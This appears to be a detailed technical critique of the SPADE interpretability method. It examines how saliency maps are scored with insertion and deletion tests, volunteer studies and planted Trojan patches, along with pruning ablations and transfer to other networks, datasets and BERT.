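The insertion and deletion tests can score a saliency map without a Trojan. Both use the map's ranking of all pixels in a clean photo. In the insertion test, the researcher adds the pixels to a blank image, most important first, and records the network's confidence in its original prediction as the pixels are added. In the deletion test, the researcher removes the pixels from the full photo in the same order and again records the confidence. Each test's score is the area under the confidence curve, with confidence measured relative to that on the full photo. A good map should have a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

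Suppose a photo has four equal blocks. As the blocks are restored in the order given by the map, the relative confidence rises from 0 to 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The area under the line through these points is 0.70. A worse order might give 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, for an area of 0.30.

Moakhar and colleagues measure confidence on the dense model even for SPADE's maps, so a map scores well only if its pixels matter to that model. Unlike the Trojan AUC, this test would expose the invented boat explanation that credits the water, because blanking out the water doesn't change the dense model's output. But the test checks only the pixels, so a map can score well even if the trace reaches the right pixels through the wrong neurons.

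| Method | Insertion, dense | Insertion, FastSPADE | Deletion, dense | Deletion, FastSPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 29.90 | 34.26 | 14.95 | 12.40 |
| Gradient × input | 37.36 | 41.04 | 10.23 | 8.42 |
| DeepLift | 42.65 | 45.26 | 7.78 | 7.23 |
| LRP | 46.34 | 52.92 | 9.71 | 10.35 |
| Guided Backprop | 43.95 | 43.99 | 9.48 | 9.70 |
| Guided GradCAM | 53.90 | 51.67 | 10.16 | 9.92 |
| LIME | 73.19 | 65.42 | 14.69 | 16.31 |
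| Occlusion | 32.76 | 48.95 | 11.58 | 9.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 41.10 | 43.85 | 8.79 | 7.03 |
| GradientSHAP | 40.62 | 44.60 | 8.81 | 7.23 |
| Average | 44.18 | 47.20 | 10.62 | 9.82 |

FastSPADE improves insertion for eight of the ten methods and deletion for seven, though the text of the SPADE paper claims eight for both. The text also gives the average improvement in deletion as 9.80%. That figure is probably a misprint, because the table shows a drop of 0.80 points, about 7.5% of the dense score. The sparse final layer does little here too. It averages 44.64 for insertion and 10.91 for deletion, and the deletion score is slightly worse than the dense model's.

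The averages don't show how much the methods differ. More than half of the total insertion gain comes from Occlusion, and the other nine methods gain about 1.6 points on average. Guided GradCAM does worse on insertion, and LRP and Guided Backprop do worse on deletion.

LIME is the only method that gets worse on both. Its insertion score of 73.19 on the dense model is by far the best in the table, and pruning lowers it by almost eight points. On Trojan patches, the same version of SPADE improved LIME by more than three points, so a developer who uses LIME would draw opposite conclusions from the two tests. LIME and Occlusion both work by masking parts of the photo, so masking alone can't explain why pruning worsens LIME's results and improves Occlusion's so much.

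Moakhar and colleagues also tuned the ratios on the insertion score itself, which removes the need for a backdoored network. The averages barely changed, at 47.25 and 9.81. This version improved seven methods on insertion and eight on deletion, although the text again gives eight for both. LIME still reached only 68.76 on insertion. The search could have left every layer dense, so it should not have done worse than the dense model on the photos used for tuning. LIME's lower score therefore suggests that ratios chosen on a small set of photos don't always suit new ones.

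A photo with thousands of pixels missing is also unlike the images the network was trained on. If the confidence falls, the network may have lost the evidence for "boat", or it may just be responding erratically to the missing pixels. Cai and colleagues cite work from 2024 showing that one can search directly for the order of removal that changes the prediction most, and that this order needn't reflect how the model reaches its prediction.

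One remedy is the remove-and-retrain test that Khakzar and colleagues used for PruneGrad, which retrains the network on the altered photos so that it can adapt to them. But in this test, many popular saliency methods surprisingly did no better than removing pixels at random. Cai and colleagues trace this partly to pixels with strongly negative scores, which count against the predicted class and so remain when the highest-scoring pixels are removed. These pixels often contain useful information about the object, and the retrained network learns to use it. Its accuracy therefore stays high, which makes the saliency method look worse than it is.

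One recommended method keeps the top-ranked pixels, removes the rest, and checks how well the network can learn from what remains. It retrains only the last layer, to save time and stay close to the original network. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. The method still changes part of the network under study, and it tests whether the chosen pixels are useful for the task, which is not quite the same as whether they caused one particular prediction.

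### Asking volunteers

Because feature visualisation gives no pixel scores, Moakhar and colleagues tested it with people. They took 100 photos that a clean ResNet50 had misclassified. For both the correct class and the predicted class, they ran the saliency method Score-CAM on the dense model to find the region that mattered most, and they kept only photos in which the two regions didn't overlap.

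A volunteer saw the photo, both regions, and a visualisation of the neuron for one of the two classes, made from either the dense model or a SPADE trace. Without being told which class's neuron it showed, the volunteer had to choose the region that activates the neuron or decline to answer. For the traces, the researchers pruned the last of ResNet50's four main blocks to a sparsity ratio of 0.99, without any tuning. The 24 volunteers completed 746 tasks, with a prize of 40 euros for the most accurate.

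| Response | Dense visualisation | SPADE visualisation |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with Score-CAM | 56.7% | 69.8% |
| Disagrees with Score-CAM | 20.4% | 17.8% |
| Declined to answer | 22.9% | 12.6% |

Most of the 13-point gain comes from more volunteers answering instead of declining. If everyone who declined had tossed a coin, agreement would have risen by only eight points, from about 68% to 76%. Among those who did answer, it rose from 73.6% to 79.9%. Assuming that the tasks were split evenly and the answers were independent, the 13-point gain is nearly four standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The gain among those who answered is less than two standard errors. The pictures clearly made people more willing to choose, but the evidence that those who chose were more often right is much weaker.

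A "right" answer also means only that the volunteer agreed with Score-CAM. Moakhar and colleagues ran Score-CAM on the dense model, and they conclude from this that what volunteers learn from SPADE applies to that model. This does rule out the possibility that SPADE's pictures match only regions found in the pruned network. But Score-CAM is itself an explanation method, and nobody has checked it on these photos. It shows the network partly masked images, so it also relies on unnatural inputs.

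The instructions also limit what the volunteers' choices can show. In the training example, volunteers had to pick the crop that more closely resembled the visualisation, so the task is mostly about matching pictures. Someone who sees flames in a visualisation can match them to the flame in a photo, but this doesn't show that the network would change its answer if the flame were gone. A SPADE visualisation may also look more like parts of the photo just because it comes from a network pruned to fit that photo. That alone can't help a volunteer choose between the two regions, because pruning doesn't favour either class.

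Wong and colleagues asked annotators to guess which image a model would score highest for a class. These guesses could be checked more reliably because the correct answer came from the model's own scores. Casper and colleagues planted Trojans and asked 1,000 participants to pick the trigger from eight choices after seeing visualisations from various methods. Participants picked the right trigger no more than half the time with any single method. Repeating the survey with SPADE visualisations would allow answers to be checked against a known cause, though the same doubts about planted triggers would apply.

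### Better answer keys

Trojan patches are one of several ways to compare saliency maps with actual ground truth, although Moakhar and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, they are the only one. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, list several others, including computer-generated scenes with questions about particular objects. Each alternative has its own gaps. In these scenes, for example, the researcher knows which object the answer depends on, but the objects cast shadows, so some of the evidence may lie outside their outlines.

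Yang and colleagues argue that a fair test should leave the network and the kind of image unchanged, have a verifiable correct answer, and use a score that changes when the explanation map does. Deletion tests change the kind of image, and remove-and-retrain tests change the network. Earlier Trojan tests do better, but can't guarantee that the patch alone changed the prediction.

Yang and colleagues' own benchmark still uses backdoors, but it replaces the pixels that the map highlights in each patched photo with those from the clean original. A good map should switch the backdoor off with few replacements. This method avoids leaving holes in the photo, and a map no longer necessarily loses points for finding only the part of the patch that the network uses. They rate this benchmark highest in their comparison, at 3.5 out of 4, though they wrote the criteria themselves.

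Ya and colleagues change the training instead. While planting the backdoor, they repeatedly search for the most effective trigger that differs from the intended one, and train the network not to respond to it. The outline of the patch is then a better ground truth for scoring explanations. However, the training also makes the network even less like an ordinary one, which is a drawback for testing SPADE.

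Planted backdoors are still in use. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) uses them to test methods that trace a prediction back to the training examples responsible for it. Each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 gets its own 3 × 3 pixel trigger, and the correct answer is the set of training images that carried it. Whether the network relies on the whole trigger or only a corner of it matters less here, because it learned from the same training images either way.

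For saliency maps of ordinary photos, Cai and colleagues still assume that no ground truth exists and try to improve the indirect tests. SPADE's Trojan results could be tested more rigorously with little extra work. Moakhar and colleagues already check each photo with and without its patch, so they have the image pairs needed for the pixel-restoring test of Yang and colleagues.

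## Which pruning settings does the gain depend on?

SPADE's average Trojan AUC of 96.55 on ResNet50 was measured with one combination of settings. Moakhar and colleagues pruned all layers in parallel with the slow but accurate OBC solver, at ratios found by searching on 100 photos. They fitted each trace to cropped and recoloured copies of the photo under study. A developer will probably want to change some of these settings, if only to save time, so Moakhar and colleagues ran ablations on ResNet50 and ImageNet, varying one choice at a time and measuring the Trojan AUC again.

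Some changes to the pruning settings lower the score by less than a point, while others bring it close to 50%, the score of a random map. The tests used 100, 111 or 140 patched photos, and the dense model's average score over the saliency methods ranges from 90.1 to 91.0 on these sets. Comparing each score with the dense model's score on the same photos is therefore safer than comparing it with scores from another test.

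### Pruning order and the search for ratios

Four of the ablations concern the order of pruning and how the researchers find the ratios. The last column gives the share of the gain over the dense model that remains after each change.

| Change | Solver | Dense | Before the change | After the change | Gain left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search on 30 photos instead of 100 | SparseGPT | 91.01 | 94.34 | 93.97 | 89% |
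| Layers pruned one after another | SparseGPT | 91.0 | 94.3 | 93.2 | 65% |
| Search with the fast solver, pruning with the accurate one | OBC | 91.01 | 96.55 | 94.58 | 64% |
| Fixed schedule instead of a search | OBC | 90.09 | 95.78 | 93.51 | 60% |

A search on 30 photos takes less than a third of the time and gives practically equivalent results. The raw gradient and LIME lose about 1.4 points each, but three other methods improve slightly.

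Sequential pruning lets each layer correct for earlier errors, yet the average fell by about a point, with the largest loss for LRP, from 98.0 to 94.7. The average loss is small on a 100-point scale, but it removes about a third of the fast solver's 3.3-point gain over the dense model. The paper doesn't mention a new search for pruning ratios for the sequential version, so it may have used ratios that suited parallel pruning. A layer that compensates for earlier errors may also use its connections differently from the dense model, which would bring the output closer to the original without improving the map.

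The fixed schedule removes nothing from the first layer and 99% from the last. In between, the ratio rises linearly, rounded to the nearest of the eight ratios the search uses. With this schedule, all ten saliency methods still beat the dense model.

Part of SPADE's gain may come from fitting the settings to the test, because the search maximises the same score that Moakhar and colleagues report. The schedule doesn't use any saliency score, and it still gains 3.4 of the 5.7 points. It isn't entirely independent of the test, because the idea of pruning later layers more heavily came from the ratios that the search had found. But a single straight line leaves much less room for fitting than a separate choice for each of about 50 layers. The schedule also gives all ten saliency methods the same trace, so any difference between two maps of the same photo comes from the methods alone.

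Moakhar and colleagues found that the schedule does not work well with the fast solver. They give no figures, but suggest that a less accurate solver needs more carefully chosen ratios. A developer can therefore use the schedule with the slower solver, which takes more than 15 minutes per photo, or search for ratios once and use the fast solver, which takes seconds per photo.

Searching with the fast solver and pruning with the accurate one gives 94.58, compared with 94.34 when the fast solver prunes with the same ratios. Moakhar and colleagues write that ratios "transfer well" in this direction, but at fixed ratios the accurate solver adds only a quarter of a point. The remaining two points of its advantage appear only when the search also uses the accurate solver, which leads to heavier pruning, especially in the later layers.

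The likely reason is that the accurate solver can remove more connections before the trace goes wrong, and the extra removal sharpens the map. This would also explain why ratios from the accurate solver fail with the fast one, as Moakhar and colleagues report, again without figures. At those ratios, the fast solver's cruder correction probably does too much damage. A good ratio therefore depends on the solver as well as the network, and anyone who publishes a list of ratios needs to say which solver they belong to.

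### Altered copies, and why noise hurts

Moakhar and colleagues also tried different ways of altering the photo to make the batch of copies. The table adds a second score, the Pointing Game, from the first version of their paper. This is the percentage of photos in which the map's highest-scoring pixel lies inside the patch. If the patches measure 64 × 64 pixels, a random map would score about 8%.

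| Copies made with | Trojan AUC | Pointing Game | Methods with a higher AUC than dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Dense model, no pruning) | 90.1 | 77.6 | |
| Colour changes and crops (usual recipe) | 95.6 | 85.9 | 10 of 10 |
| Masked areas and crops | 95.3 | 86.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Masked areas | 94.8 | 85.8 | 10 of 10 |
| Colour changes, noise and crops | 92.9 | 81.7 | 7 of 10 |
| Noise and crops | 92.7 | 79.9 | 7 of 10 |
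| Noise | 91.9 | 79.1 | 7 of 10 |

Adding noise to the usual recipe halves the gain, even though it makes the copies more diverse. With noise in the batch, DeepLift, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM all do worse than without pruning. Moakhar and colleagues conclude that the alterations need not be chosen carefully as long as they are diverse and strong enough. This is true of the first three recipes, but not of the one with noise. A more useful rule would be to vary the crop, the colours or the visible area, and to leave out noise.

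The noise is faint, with a variance of only 0.001, so its effect may seem surprising. The solver's objective offers a possible explanation. Let x be the inputs to a neuron on one copy of the photo, and d the change that pruning makes to the neuron's weights. Without noise, the squared error is (d·x)². If each input also carries independent noise with variance σ², the expected error becomes

(d·x)² + σ²‖d‖²

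The first term depends on the photo, and a connection from an inactive detector adds nothing to it. The second term grows as a weight changes more, whether or not its input is active on this photo. Noise therefore makes the solver keep weights because they are large, as a method that prunes for all images at once might do. Adding noise is mathematically the same as adding a number to each diagonal entry of XXᵀ, the usual remedy when the matrix has no inverse. The formula is exact only for the first layer, because noise in deeper layers is no longer independent from one input to the next. Nobody seems to have checked whether this preference for large weights is what lowers the score.

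Masking seems to work particularly well for some saliency methods. Occlusion scores 95.2 with masked copies, up from 94.6 with the usual recipe, and LIME scores 96.1, up from 95.4. Both methods test the network on partly covered photos, so a trace fitted to such photos may be more accurate on them. But LIME also scores 96.1 with noise alone, which this doesn't explain.

### Only the last block tolerates heavy pruning

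ResNet50 has an initial layer, four blocks of many layers each, and a final layer that produces the class scores. Moakhar and colleagues pruned one of these parts at a time to a ratio of 0.99 and left everything else dense. The weight counts in the table are those of a standard ResNet50.

| Part pruned | Weights in this part | Weights left | Trojan AUC | Pointing Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 90.3 | 73.1 |
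| Final layer | 2.0 million | 20,000 | 90.4 | 75.5 |
| Block 4 | 15 million | 150,000 | 95.6 | 82.5 |
| Block 3 | 7.1 million | 71,000 | 57.4 | 14.8 |
| Block 2 | 1.2 million | 12,000 | 62.8 | 19.4 |
| Block 1 | 0.2 million | 2,000 | 68.1 | 28.3 |

Pruning only the last block gains 5.3 points, while ratios from the full search gained 5.5 on a similar set of 100 photos. A single ratio for one block therefore gives almost the whole benefit without a search. Consistent with this, most of the improvement during the search came from the last four layers.

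Moakhar and colleagues say in the first version of the paper that pruning only this block saves a good deal of solver time. With OBC the saving is probably modest, because this block contains the wide layers that take most of OBC's time. Pruning only this block would save much more time on the search.

Pruning only the final layer barely raises the average, even though the researchers prune it separately for each photo. Wong and colleagues' sparse final layer, which is the same for all photos, raised the average by a similarly small amount. LRP benefited most in both cases. The gain therefore depends partly on which layers are pruned.

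The same ratio works badly in the earlier blocks. After pruning in block 3, DeepLift, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP score between 50.2 and 50.4, which is no better than chance. Moakhar and colleagues believe that the late layers tolerate more pruning because their neurons mix more features, most of which are irrelevant to a given photo. Early layers detect edges and curves, which appear in nearly every photo.

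Blocks 1, 2 and 3 have 9, 12 and 18 main layers, and their scores, all bad, fall in that order. With parallel pruning, errors can build up over a long run of pruned layers. But depth can be only part of the explanation, because block 4 also has nine main layers and is not harmed. The number of weights left can't explain the order of the three bad scores, because block 1 keeps the fewest weights and has the best score of the three.

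Moakhar and colleagues write that the sparsity ratio is "fairly robust", with good results between 0.8 and 0.995, but they tested this range only on the last block of ResNet50. In the earlier blocks, a ratio of 0.99 takes the score well below that of the dense model. The fixed schedule removes roughly 40% to 80% of the weights in block 3 and still gives good maps, so that block must tolerate moderate pruning, at least in combination with the rest of the schedule. They don't report the ratio above which pruning block 3 stops giving good maps.

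For the last block, the gain persists across a wide range of pruning ratios, even though the resulting traces have very little in common. A ratio of 0.8 leaves about 3 million weights, while 0.995 leaves about 75,000, or one fortieth as many. Even if the larger trace contains every connection in the smaller one, their Jaccard index is at most 0.025. This wide range is helpful for someone who only wants a better saliency map, but it is a reason for caution when the goal is to identify which connections produced the label, because the quality of the map hardly indicates whether the answer is 3 million connections or 75,000.

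### The trace has to come from the photo itself

The choice of images for the solver has the largest effect. Moakhar and colleagues kept the same 100 test photos and saliency methods but made the traces from other images. They used altered copies, as usual, for traces from a single photo and unaltered photos for traces from many. The Pointing Game scores are in the first version of the paper.

| Trace made from | Trojan AUC | Pointing Game |
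|---|---|---|
| (Dense model, no trace) | 90.1 | 77.6 |
| The photo itself | 95.6 | 86.2 |
| Another photo with the same patch | 69.7 | 36.2 |
| 10,240 photos with the same patch | 69.4 | 34.1 |
| A random ImageNet photo | 59.3 | 20.7 |
| Another photo of the same class | 58.3 | 16.2 |
| Many photos of the same class | 56.0 | 11.9 |
| 10,240 random ImageNet photos | 56.0 | 15.4 |

(For the row with many photos of the same class, Moakhar and colleagues mention 10,240 photos in one place and all training photos of the class in another. ImageNet has only about 1,200 training photos per class, so the smaller number must be right.)

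Every trace made from other images is far worse than no trace. Moakhar and colleagues infer that pruning alone doesn't improve explanations, and that it is critical to prune with "the same or similar samples". Their results give little support for the "similar" part, because the most similar alternative they tried, a photo with the same patch, did 20 points worse than not pruning.

It makes sense that a photo of the same class is no better than a random one, because the class is the photo's real subject, such as a wolf, while the map has to explain the planted label, such as "goose". The evidence for "goose" is mainly the emoji, so another wolf photo without the emoji is no more likely than a photo of a teapot to make the solver keep the emoji's connections. For an ordinary prediction, two photos of the same class often share the relevant evidence, so the result might be different, but the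 Trojan test can't show whether it is.

The poor result with the same patch is more informative because both photos contain the main cause of the planted label. But the solver has to reproduce each layer's entire output, most of which concerns the background, so a trace made from an emoji on a beach keeps what the network needs for beaches as well as for the emoji. A kitchen photo with the same emoji activates different detectors, and the trace may have cut their connections or given them unsuitable weights. Using 10,240 backgrounds instead of one doesn't solve the problem.

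This limits how a developer can use a trace. Suppose the trace of one misclassified photo points to an emoji, and the developer wants to know whether the same fault affects a hundred other photos. Even if the fault is identical, the developer cannot apply the first trace to them and has to prune the network again for each photo, then compare the resulting maps.

Moakhar and colleagues don't report an edge-detector baseline, but the scores for individual saliency methods also offer a rough substitute. With a trace from one random photo, seven of the ten methods average about 51.5, which is close to chance. LRP still scores 81.3, Guided Backprop 80.8 and Guided GradCAM 70.3. These three presumably still find the patch because it stands out visually, although some of what the network learned about the patch may have survived the pruning. This makes their high scores in the main results less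 impressive.

### Were the ratios wrong for the other images?

Besides the image source, the pruning ratio may also contribute to these very low scores, because a ratio that is harmless for one photo can badly distort the output for another. Suppose a neuron adds the outputs of a fur detector and a wheel detector, each with weight 1, and the ratio allows it only one connection. For a photo of a cat, the solver can drop the wheel connection without changing the neuron's output. If the resulting trace then processes a photo of a car, the neuron outputs 0, while in the dense model it outputs 1. Fitting the trace to both photos together doesn't help, because one connection still has to be removed. With a ratio of zero, the neuron would keep both connections and output 1 for each photo.

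So it matters whether Moakhar and colleagues searched for new ratios for each image source. They write that they computed the ratios "once for all examples", and they don't mention a new search in describing this ablation. The instructions for their published code don't list separate ratios for it either.

The scores are better evidence that Moakhar and colleagues did not run a new search. A search can always leave every layer dense, and the dense model scores 90, so it is hard to see how a new search could have ended at 56. They almost certainly used pruning ratios that suited traces made from the photo itself.

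The ablation therefore changes the image source and also uses ratios that no longer fit, so the difference of almost 40 points between the first and last traces doesn't isolate the benefit of pruning for the right photo. If the researchers had searched again for ratios, the other sources would probably have reached at least about 90, and the advantage of the photo itself would shrink to 5.5 points or less. The result supports the narrower claim that, at the heavy pruning that works best for SPADE, a trace is useful only for the photo it came from.

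A simpler check would be to count how often each kind of trace still gives the dense model's prediction. In the first version of the paper, Moakhar and colleagues found that traces agree with the dense model 96.5% of the time. They first had to recalibrate batch normalisation, which rescales the network's activations using stored averages, because those averages no longer fit after pruning. They report no such figure for traces made from other images. If most of those traces no longer produce the planted label, their maps are meant to explain a prediction that the traces don't make, and a low score is weak evidence about the effect of the image source.

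### A network that is sparse for every photo

A sparsely trained network avoids part of this difficulty, because training can adapt the remaining weights to the loss of the others. Moakhar and colleagues compared SPADE with a network in which correlation-aware pruning had removed 98% of the weights. Averaged over nine saliency methods (all except LRP), the sparse network scores 89.4, the dense model without SPADE 91.0, and the dense model with SPADE 96.3.

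Using the same sparse network for all photos makes the maps slightly worse on average, though not for every method. The raw gradient improves from 87.9 to 90.6, while Guided Backprop falls from 95.7 to 88.9. This result, together with the tiny gain from Wong and colleagues' sparse final layer, is the best evidence that pruning needs to be specific to the photo, but it comes from only one network at one level of sparsity. The sparse network also had to learn the planted labels itself and may respond to a different part of the patch, which would distort its score.

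A sparse network may make different mistakes from the dense one that a developer has to debug, even if its maps are excellent. Iofinova (2026), a co-author of SPADE, found in *On the Utility and Effects of Efficiency in Artificial Neural Networks* that heavier pruning makes vision models more biased, largely because they become less certain about marginal cases. The effect of pruning a whole network on its interpretability is still in dispute. Suwal, Bhusal and colleagues (2025) call it unclear in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, and Zhang (2026) says the same of sparsity in vision transformers in *Sparse but not Simpler*.

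The location of the removed connections, and the photo used to choose them, evidently matter more to SPADE's gain than the number removed. The sparse network keeps about half a million of a ResNet50's roughly 25.5 million weights. A trace in which only the last block is pruned to 0.99 keeps more than 10 million, about twenty times as many, and gives clearly better maps, so having fewer connections cannot by itself explain why SPADE works. A trace of that size is far too large for anyone to read connection by connection, so a person still sees it only through a saliency map or a visualisation.

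## Does the gain carry over to other datasets, architectures and kinds of data?

Moakhar and colleagues also tested SPADE on two more image datasets, two more image networks and one language model. They tuned the pruning ratios for each image network on ImageNet, then used the same ratios on the other datasets. The ImageNet results for the new networks therefore involve retuning, while the results on the other datasets show how SPADE performs without retuning for each dataset. The table gives average Trojan AUCs with the accurate solver.

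| Network | Dataset | Pruning ratios | Dense | SPADE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | searched here | 91.01 | 96.55 | 5.5 |
| MobileNet-V2 | ImageNet | searched here | 89.61 | 92.51 | 2.9 |
| ConvNext-T | ImageNet | searched here | 86.92 | 89.56 | 2.6 |
| ResNet50 | CelebA | kept from ImageNet | 80.71 | 88.80 | 8.1 |
| ResNet50 | Food-101 | kept from ImageNet | 83.54 | 95.33 | 11.8 |
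| MobileNet-V2 | CelebA | kept from ImageNet | 89.84 | 92.83 | 3.0 |
| ConvNext-T | CelebA | kept from ImageNet | 90.56 | 91.94 | 1.4 |

The average improves in all seven cases, so the gain isn't limited to one dataset or network, although its size varies widely. None of the transfers is between different architectures.

### Faces and food with ImageNet settings

CelebA contains 200,000 faces, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "young" or "moustache". Food-101 contains 101,000 photos of 101 kinds of food. Moakhar and colleagues planted four patches in the training data of each. On CelebA, a patch overrides all 40 labels, and the saliency map has to explain one of the labels that changed. These are the results for ResNet50.

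| Method | CelebA, dense | CelebA, SPADE | Food-101, dense | Food-101, SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 73.52 | 92.81 | 69.13 | 94.62 |
| Gradient × input | 68.26 | 92.09 | 66.09 | 93.48 |
| DeepLift | 87.76 | 91.21 | 89.41 | 95.18 |
| LRP | 86.82 | 96.80 | 87.26 | 98.64 |
| Guided Backprop | 97.87 | 96.63 | 98.26 | 98.44 |
| Guided GradCAM | 88.89 | 89.13 | 97.57 | 97.61 |
| LIME | 75.58 | 62.42 | 91.76 | 93.66 |
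| Occlusion | 65.12 | 79.27 | 75.87 | 91.45 |
| Integrated Gradients | 83.01 | 93.40 | 80.02 | 95.11 |
| GradientSHAP | 80.23 | 94.25 | 80.05 | 95.10 |

Food-101 is a harder test of the settings than CelebA. The CelebA network started from ImageNet weights, so many of its detectors may still resemble the ImageNet detectors for which the search chose the ratios. The Food-101 network started from random weights and shares only its architecture with the ImageNet network. Yet all ten methods improved on Food-101, compared with eight on CelebA. For ResNet50 at least, good ratios seem to depend more on the architecture than on what the network has learned.

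The gains are larger than on ImageNet partly because the dense maps were worse to begin with. SPADE closes 62% of the gap to a perfect score of 100 on ImageNet, 72% on Food-101 and 42% on CelebA. By this measure, the benefit is larger on Food-101 than on ImageNet and about a third smaller on CelebA.

LIME's 13-point fall on CelebA is the worst result in these tests. Its Pointing Game score, which Moakhar and colleagues report only in the first version of the paper, also drops, from 55% to 35%. The face images can't be the whole cause, because LIME gains 9.5 points on the same dataset with MobileNet-V2. The ratios found for LIME on ResNet50 may transfer badly. A developer who reused them would notice the loss only by testing on the new dataset, and avoiding such a test is a large part of the appeal of fixed settings.

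On average, the Pointing Game score rises from 53.2 to 66.4 on CelebA and from 57.0 to 86.0 on Food-101, though four of the ten methods get worse on CelebA. (The paper gives the sample as 100 photos per dataset, but Pointing Game scores such as 50.67% and 33.05% are impossible with 100 photos. The scores fit 150 faces and 118 photos of food.)

Someone who already used the best method on the dense network would gain little or nothing from SPADE. Guided Backprop scores 97.87 on the dense CelebA network, higher than any method scores on CelebA with SPADE. On Food-101 the best score rises only from 98.26 to 98.64. Guided Backprop's maps may just follow the patch's contours, but the large average gains come from methods that scored well below it on the dense network.

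The transfers change the background, the labels and the network's weights, but in all three datasets the map has to highlight a small colourful picture pasted onto a photo. The tests therefore don't show whether ImageNet ratios would help if, for example, a network recognised a soup by a colour and texture that fill half the picture. The closest evidence comes from ImageNet itself, where ratios tuned on patches raised the insertion score by three points on clean photos. Moakhar and colleagues report no insertion or deletion scores for CelebA or Food-101.

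### Two networks with their own ratios

MobileNet-V2 is a small network for phones, with about 3.5 million weights, compared with 25.5 million in ResNet50. ConvNext-T has about 28.6 million weights and borrows design ideas from transformers, the architecture behind most language models. MobileNet-V2 and ConvNext-T both split the work of an ordinary convolution between depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel separately, and pointwise convolutions, which mix the channels.

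Moakhar and colleagues pruned the pointwise and fully connected layers and left the depthwise ones dense. They don't explain why, but it probably makes little difference. Depthwise layers hold only 1 or 2% of the weights in these networks, and each of their neurons takes input from a single channel, so they have no connections from unrelated detectors to prune.

They also left out LRP, whose rules assume ReLU. MobileNet-V2 caps ReLU at 6, and ConvNext-T uses GELU, a smooth function that can output small negative values. DeepLift and gradient × input behave identically in these networks, so they share one row, leaving eight methods. The shorter list doesn't explain the smaller gains, because on the same eight methods ResNet50 gains between 4.7 and 5.6 points on ImageNet, depending on which of the two merged methods one counts.

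Only seven of the eight methods are effectively different, because Guided Backprop and the raw gradient have almost the same scores on both networks. On ResNet50, by contrast, their scores are almost eight points apart. The two methods differ only at ReLU layers, and the software presumably detected no ordinary ReLU layers in the two networks where the scores match. The averages therefore count the raw gradient twice, which raises the ImageNet gains by about 0.2 points.

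The choice of solver matters in a different way for each network.

| Network | Gain on ImageNet with SPADE | Gain on ImageNet with FastSPADE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 5.54 | 3.33 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 2.90 | none |
| ConvNext-T | 2.64 | 3.50 |

Moakhar and colleagues report that FastSPADE did not improve on the dense model for MobileNet-V2, but they give no figures. They believe that such a small network needs highly accurate pruning. This is plausible, because a neuron with fewer inputs has fewer ways to compensate for a badly chosen removal. So a developer with this network has to use the slow solver, which took 12 minutes per photo according to the first version of the paper. The gain on MobileNet-V2 is also less clear than the AUC suggests. Its average Pointing Game score on ImageNet rose only from 87.19 to 87.41, while ConvNext-T's rose from 77.98 to 83.08.

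Size can't explain why the fast solver does better on ConvNext-T, which is slightly larger than ResNet50. Most of the fast solver's advantage comes from Integrated Gradients, which loses 1.58 points with the accurate solver and gains 4.40 with the fast one. The other seven methods gain an average of 3.2 points with the accurate solver and 3.4 with the fast one, so the two solvers are almost equal on them.

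The loss for Integrated Gradients may be a copying error. Its SPADE score in the table is 85.93, the same as DeepLift's, although the two methods' dense scores are six points apart. In the first version of the paper, which used a different set of photos, Integrated Gradients gained 2.12 points.

The printed loss contradicts the accompanying text, where Moakhar and colleagues state that SPADE improves every saliency method on ConvNext-T and ImageNet. That claim matched the table in the first version. The main text also gives the average gain on ConvNext-T as 3.99 points, while the current table has 2.64. The first version already had 3.99 in the text but 3.09 in the table, so 3.99 was probably a misprint that nobody corrected. FastSPADE doesn't improve every method either, because Occlusion loses 1.08 points with it.

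The gain on ConvNext-T might be larger without noise in the altered copies, since noise halved the gain on ResNet50. Moakhar and colleagues don't report testing ConvNext-T without noise.

The best layers to prune also differ. The search pruned the later layers most heavily in ResNet50 and MobileNet-V2, but the middle layers in ConvNext-T. The straight-line schedule that works for ResNet50 would therefore put the heaviest pruning in the wrong place for ConvNext-T, and so might the shortcut of pruning only the last block. ResNet50 also tolerates more pruning overall than the other two. Moakhar and colleagues attribute this to its larger size, but that can explain only the difference from MobileNet-V2, because ResNet50 is not larger than ConvNext-T.

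So there is no simple rule yet for a network with a new design. A developer has to rerun the search, which requires either planted patches or the insertion score, and find out which solver works.

### A small test on text

The only test outside images uses BERT, a transformer that processes text. Moakhar and colleagues pruned only the classification head, the last step, which turns BERT's summary of a text into a score for each class. All the layers that relate words to one another stayed dense. In the standard base version, the summary consists of 768 numbers, so a simple head for two classes has about 1,500 weights, out of about 110 million in the whole model.

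They made the batch of copies by replacing words with synonyms and by randomly inserting, swapping or deleting words. These changes are riskier than cropping a photo or changing its colours, because deleting the word "not" can turn a bad review into a good one.

They then used a version of Integrated Gradients to score each token (a word or piece of a word), and tested the scores with two measures. DFFOT is the share of texts in which removing the highest-scoring token changes the model's decision, so higher is better. DFMIT is the average share of a text's tokens they had to remove, highest score first, before the decision changed, so lower is better.

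Suppose the model labels the six-word review "A slow but truly wonderful film" as positive, and removing "wonderful" alone changes the label. If the map ranks this word first, the review counts towards DFFOT, and its DFMIT value is 1/6, or about 0.17. If the map ranks two unimportant words ahead of it, the review doesn't count towards DFFOT, and its DFMIT value is 3/6, or 0.5.

| Dataset | DFFOT, dense | DFFOT, SPADE | DFMIT, dense | DFMIT, SPADE |
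|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.1835 | 0.1766 | 0.3604 | 0.3425 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.0351 | 0.0372 | 0.4285 | 0.4208 |

SPADE does better in three of the four comparisons and worse on DFFOT for film reviews (SST-2), but the differences are tiny. The two DFFOT scores for SST-2 correspond to 160 and 154 of the 872 sentences in its standard validation set, so SPADE does worse by six sentences. Its gain on DFMIT for the same dataset is 0.018, or about a third of a word in a 20-word sentence.

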